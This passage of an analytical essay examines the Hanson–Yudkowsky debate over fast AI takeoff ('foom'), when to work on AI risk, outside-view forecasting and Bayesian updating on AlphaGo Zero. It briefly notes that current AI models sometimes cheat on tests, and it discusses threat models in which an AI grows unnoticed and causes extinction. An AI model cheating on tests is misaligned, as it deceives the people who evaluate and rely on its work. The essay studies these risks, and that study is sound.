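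Faster progress also makes a lead more valuable. If research efficiency doubles every 14 months, a laboratory six months ahead is about 1.35 times as efficient as its rival. If it doubles every three months, the same lead makes the laboratory four times as efficient. A laboratory that kept its best model for its own research might widen the gap further. This part of Yudkowsky's case has strengthened the most since 2022.

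But every leading laboratory now has AI researchers, and they all have to wait for chips, electricity and long training runs. Choosing experiments better reduces the computing needed but doesn't eliminate it. For now, the evidence fits several large companies speeding up together much better than one small project speeding up alone.

### Whether work on AI risk can wait

Because Hanson doubted foom, he advised against putting much effort into AI risk yet. He argued that people usually learn to control a technology by working with real examples, and that someone in the year 1000 could have done little to prepare for cars or international courts. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he added that money invested now would pay for far more research later. Until then, he thought, ordinary checks should be enough. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them where passengers were waiting, the firm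 would soon notice and replace it, and liability insurance could cover harm to others. He accepted that foom would be a reason to start early, because it would come without warning, and that a few people should keep watch.

The benefit of saving depends almost entirely on how long the wait is. At a return of 5 percent a year, a dollar grows to about $132 in a century but only $1.63 in ten years and $1.16 in three. Waiting multiplies the budget many times over on Hanson's timeline, but on a short one it adds little and delays research by years that extra money may not make up for.

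Several people made that last point in the discussion of *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. One wrote that fifty average physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. The essay's author thought that some of the philosophical problems involved might take a century even if work started immediately. Another commenter argued that people who consider foom only moderately likely should still work on it first, since a danger that develops visibly will attract plenty of money later.

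Hanson replied in 2019 that general AI "isn't remotely close." Christiano had given a 15 percent chance that human labor would be obsolete within ten years and 35 percent within twenty. Hanson called such numbers "crazy extreme" and offered to bet against them. Neither period is over, and human labor is clearly not obsolete. But Hanson's case for waiting rested on his claim that general AI was not close as well as on his doubts about foom.

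*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 response by a writer who fears that AI will cause human extinction, agrees that nobody in 1500 could have planned how to control the organizations of the twentieth century. But it argues that AI is different, because people in 1500 did not expect those organizations within a decade or two and did not risk extinction if their first attempt at control failed. One commenter answered that an AI's owners would notice its growth while it was still weak, so critics could not use its later cleverness to explain why the owners had missed it. Another doubted this, because companies had no reliable measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically stop a training run.

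Hanson's advice looks best when applied to 2008. He was right that it is hard to work on controlling a machine nobody has seen. At the time, Yudkowsky hoped for an AI whose goals he could secure with new mathematics, and he was emphatically not using neural networks. The powerful systems that arrived were neural networks whose inner workings even their developers understand poorly, so detailed plans for controlling the AI he had imagined would have been of limited use.

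Large language models already existed when he repeated the advice in 2022, and they have since become the kind of concrete example he wanted to wait for. Researchers can now study models that carry out experiments, work for days on a task and sometimes cheat on tests. Saving most of the money is still reasonable for someone confident that human-level AI is a century away, but anyone who gives it even a modest chance of arriving within ten years would gain little by waiting and can start with the systems already in use.

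## How far new evidence should move a historical forecast

Hanson's advice to wait depended on his forecast, drawn from history, that human-level AI was far off. Anyone who forecasts from history has to decide which past events to count and how much to change the forecast when something new happens.

### Which past to use

AI fits into several reference classes, and they suggest very different futures.

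| Reference class | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Earlier AI booms | At most about a one in five chance that this boom leads to a revolution |
| General technologies such as electricity | Large economic effects, spread over decades |
| The farming and industrial transitions | A much faster growth mode, by about 2048 in Hanson's first estimate |
| Recent benchmark trends | AI that can take over programming in 2028 or 2029 |

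Charles Jones (2026) describes AI as, in one sense, only the latest general technology after electricity, semiconductors and the internet, and he considers how it might change the economy over the next 25 to 30 years. But he also argues that earlier technologies took over physical work or a few narrow mental tasks, which made human intelligence more valuable, whereas AI could take over intelligence itself. A forecaster who rejects earlier technologies as a reference class for that reason is using an inside-view argument to choose an outside view.

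The programming dates come from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, which extrapolates time horizons. With the group's April 2026 settings, Kokotajlo's median date was June 2028 and a colleague's was November 2029. Kokotajlo thinks an AI needs an 80 percent time horizon of one year to do the job, and his colleague thinks it needs 125 years, but this difference moves the date by only 14 months. A factor of 125 is about seven doublings, so the horizon in their model must be doubling roughly every two months by then. On a trend that steep, the date depends far more on whether the trend continues than on the required horizon.

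Some of these forecasts are compatible because they concern different events. AI could take over programming in 2028 and still need decades to change the rest of the economy. But forecasts of similar events differ by more than a century. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander relies heavily on time horizons and gives even odds of human-level AI by 2034, while Hanson's even-odds date is about 2150. Hanson's stricter definition explains only a little of the gap.

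### "Outside view" as a way to end arguments

On February 24, 2010, Yudkowsky published *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, complaining that people were using the term to stop others from arguing. He accepted that outside views work well for homework. In one study, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about earlier essays, they said they usually finished one day before, which would have been the right forecast. Students have many past essays to go by, and the next one is as similar to those as they are to each other, which Yudkowsky compared to drawing balls from one barrel.

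Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI was too different from anything before it to be treated as another case of the same kind. Hanson's list of earlier transitions ran from animal brains to industry, and Yudkowsky said he could just as easily compare AI to the origin of life or the beginning of human design. Those comparisons would suggest that people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking "pathetically overconservative." He did not trust them much either, and preferred to reason from causes and make only weak, vague predictions. Hanson's warning that people would make "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception annoyed him most, because it cast suspicion on any further argument before anyone had made it.

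Hanson replied that this was unfair, because he had spent years answering Yudkowsky's arguments in detail. He suggested comparing the concepts each of them relied on. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out a lot of detail, and he wanted to know how well earlier forecasters had done with them. This is a better test than asking whose view is more "outside," but it favors older concepts, and a new technology may need new ones.

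Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, advised people to stop using the term. He had heard people apply it to reference classes, extrapolated trends, averages of several methods, corrections for bias, deference to experts, and distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. He listed Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines both among the things people call outside views and among those they call inside views. Kokotajlo worried that the good evidence for reference classes gave unearned authority to everything else on his list of outside views. A critical reviewer answered that people misuse many useful words, and that it would be enough to ask what someone means. Kokotajlo called this milder advice sensible but stood by his own.

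Kokotajlo's more specific vocabulary helps describe Hanson's work. Hanson's count of AI booms is a reference class with five members. His fractional-progress estimate extrapolates a trend that experts judged from memory. His forecast of the next growth mode is closer to an analogy with two or three cases, and one of Kokotajlo's readers thought that calling it an outside view overstated how strong the reasoning was. The evidence from homework and building projects supports using a reference class more than it supports the other two methods, but five cases is still very few.

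Defenders of outside views can admit all this and still argue that inside views are worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, found that people who predict complicated events from their own theories often do badly. His forecasters also had many possible reference classes for each political question, and the good forecasters still chose well enough to beat the rest. AI has its own examples of unreliable inside views. In the book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec judged that machines had recently reached the intelligence of an insect. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated the same achievement to the 1970s. In the 2010s people announced it again and cited it as a reason to expect human-level AI soon.

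Inside views can also change quickly. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that making AI agents work would take another decade. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer." But he was right to change his mind. Superforecasters, who rely on base rates more than most people, were slower than AI experts to see how fast AI was improving. The defense works best for fields that change slowly.

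### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started by imitating expert players and used separate neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and used a single network for both tasks. For each move, the network proposed likely moves, and a search looked ahead through the games that might follow. The search usually found a better move than the network's first guess, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choice. The improved network then made the next search better. After three days of playing against itself, the program was stronger than any human, and it ran on only four of Google's specialized chips.

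In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. In 2008 Hanson had expected an AI's ability to come mostly from accumulated knowledge, with design playing a small part, but the program improved after DeepMind threw out centuries of Go knowledge. Hanson had also expected AI projects to depend on parts from many companies, but this program was simple and came from one laboratory. And in about two years, computers had gone from never seriously challenging a professional Go player to being far better than all of them, without an AI redesigning itself.

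Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice, and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. Human Go knowledge was also better than his description suggests. DeepMind's paper shows that the finished program chose the same move as professionals about half the time, so it had rediscovered much of what they knew.

Hanson answered that foom would require one system to outpace the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computers already had simple, general tools that were better than people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero another tool of this kind and doubted it was the last one needed. This was a good reply about a program that could only play board games, but it is less convincing about language models because they are far more general.

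In his other reply, in March 2018, Hanson wrote that one unusually large earthquake or terrorist attack should not much change anyone's estimate of how large such events tend to be, and that the same is true of one big advance in AI. "Two big lumps in a row" would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky had asked on a podcast what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending." Hanson also proposed his test of whether machine learning citations are unusually unequal.

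### What one jump is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to check the reply about earthquakes. Suppose AI progress is either smooth or lumpy. A forecaster who sees a large jump should multiply the odds in favor of smooth progress by the ratio of how likely the jump was in each case:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a jump if smooth / chance of a jump if lumpy)

Suppose a large jump has a 5 percent chance in any year if progress is smooth and a 30 percent chance if it is lumpy. A forecaster who starts with 90 percent confidence in smooth progress gives it odds of 9 to 1. A year with a large jump cuts those odds to 9 × 0.05/0.30, or 1.5 to 1, which is 60 percent confidence. A second such year cuts them to 1 to 4, or 20 percent.

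With these numbers, one jump matters a great deal. Hanson's reply works only if we start with a stronger belief in smoothness or assume that jumps are more common in a smooth world.

| Starting odds for smooth | Yearly chance of a jump if smooth | If lumpy | Confidence in smooth at the start | After one jump | After two jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 5% | 30% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| 99 to 1 | 5% | 30% | 99% | 94% | 73% |
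| 9 to 1 | 20% | 30% | 90% | 86% | 80% |

The stronger starting belief better fits what Hanson wrote. With starting odds of 99 to 1, the first jump lowers confidence in smooth progress by 5 percentage points and the second by 21, so it is easy to dismiss one jump but not two. If jumps are fairly common even when progress is generally smooth, the second jump matters little more than the first.

Hanson does start from a strong belief that foom is unlikely. In a 2023 interview with Richard Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he said his most basic objection was that nothing like it had happened before. He argued that a large company is already a kind of superintelligence that can improve itself, but only slowly. Investors put money wherever improvement is cheapest, so a project that suddenly improved much faster than everything else would have to find something they had all missed.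 He put the chance that a fast takeoff ends the world below 1 percent. This estimate doesn't imply 99 to 1 odds against lumpy progress, because foom needs much more than a few big jumps.

But a record that justifies such confidence also makes each exception count for more. If large jumps almost never happen in ordinary technologies, their yearly chance in a smooth world might be 1 percent instead of 5. One jump would then lower the odds in favor of a smooth world from 99:1 to 3.3:1.

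The comparison with earthquakes also assumes that forecasters know roughly how often large ones happen. A seismologist with records of 500 large earthquakes learns almost nothing about their frequency from one more. But someone who has counted three large jumps in sixty years of AI would estimate a rate of 5 percent a year, and a fourth jump the next year would raise the estimate to 6.6 percent, an increase of nearly a third.

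Hanson has a better defense, which is that people look for jumps in many places. Suppose they watch twenty areas of AI and talk about whichever one has just leapt ahead. If each area has a 5 percent chance of a jump in a given year, as in a smooth world, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If each has a 30 percent chance, as in a lumpy world, at least one jump is almost certain. News that some area has jumped therefore lowers odds of 9 to 1 in favor of a smooth world only to about 5.8 to 1. A forecaster would learn much more by counting the jumps, since a smooth world should produce about one a year across the twenty areas and a lumpy world about six.

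A year without a jump is also evidence. In the original example, such a year has a 95 percent chance if progress is smooth and a 70 percent chance if it is lumpy, so it raises the odds for smooth progress by a factor of 1.36. About six quiet years cancel the evidence from one jump. Quiet years get less coverage than jumps, so people who follow the news will tend to overestimate how lumpy progress is.

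Two jumps also count as separate evidence only if they are independent. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and the same laboratory followed it in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which used closely related methods. Treating them as Hanson's two lumps in a row would count much of the same evidence twice.

A surprising result favors one side of an argument only to the extent that that side expected it more than the other did. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo's rapid progress. He could still say that Hanson's view made that progress even less likely, but neither had predicted it. Mathematics in 2026 is a clearer case. The surveyed researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem was 2054, which implies about a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027 if the chance is equal every year. Todd gave the same probability, though he expected faster progress in general.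 When AI solved such a problem, the result counted heavily against both forecasts but gave almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Hanson's position from 2012 to 2026

Hanson has changed his mind less than most people who follow AI.

| Date | What he said |
|---|---|
| August 2012 | At current rates, human-level AI is at least a century away |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero is one more useful tool |
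| March 2018 | Two big lumps in a row, or unusually unequal citations, would count against him |
| September 5, 2019 | Human-level AI is still at least a century away, perhaps several |
| May 6, 2022 | New AI systems are impressive but do not make foom more likely |
| Undated, GPT-3 era | His median date is roughly 2150 |
| November 24, 2022 (podcast release) | The AI boom is near its end, or past its peak |
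| 2023 | The chance that a fast takeoff ends the world is below 1 percent |
| May 2025 | Five more years of data on job automation have not changed the results much |

Hanson has made some concessions. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he was "happy to admit" that AlphaGo looked like a lump, though he thought it was in line with the lumps in computing over the previous seventy years. In his 2022 post *Foom Update*, he accepted that recent systems did well on "an impressively wide range of tasks" with fairly simple designs, and that design had a substantial influence on their performance, though perhaps no more than in most earlier AI. This was a real change of emphasis from 2008.

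Hanson kept his main conclusions that foom was unlikely and advanced AI was a long way off. Bergal (2019), who took part in the AI Impacts interview, noted that researchers typically gave timelines of about 50 years, and thought Hanson's longer timeline explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk. In the GPT-3-era forecast, Hanson guessed that brain emulations were slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first.

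In 2022 Hanson reasoned that because advanced AI was far away, the features of current systems were only weak evidence about what it would be like. That is reasonable, but those systems are also evidence about how far away it is. Someone who dismisses each development separately as too weak to matter may miss that weak evidence adds up. If five independent developments are each 1.5 times as likely under a rival view, together they favor that view by a factor of 7.6, enough to cut the odds against it from 9 to 1 to 1.2 to 1.

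The trend since 2024 has been fairly steady, which fits Hanson's view that progress is smooth. But it has also been faster, which is evidence against a forecast that assumed the old pace would continue.

Hanson has been more willing than most forecasters to bet on his views. He offered to bet against human-level AI within thirty years and against Christiano's forecast, and neither deadline has passed. The bet that most directly tested his view of the current technology, on the revenue of products like GPT-3, went badly wrong.

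Hanson does not appear to have published a new date for human-level AI in 2025 or 2026. The description of Closer To Truth's *Robin Hanson on the Age of AI and Large Language Models*, an interview from the MindFest 2025 event, mentions prediction markets and AI consciousness but no timeline. Hanson warns in Faggella's *Robin Hanson*, an undated podcast interview, that humanity is losing the ability to adapt. His most recent known median is still roughly 2150, which dates from when GPT-3 was new.
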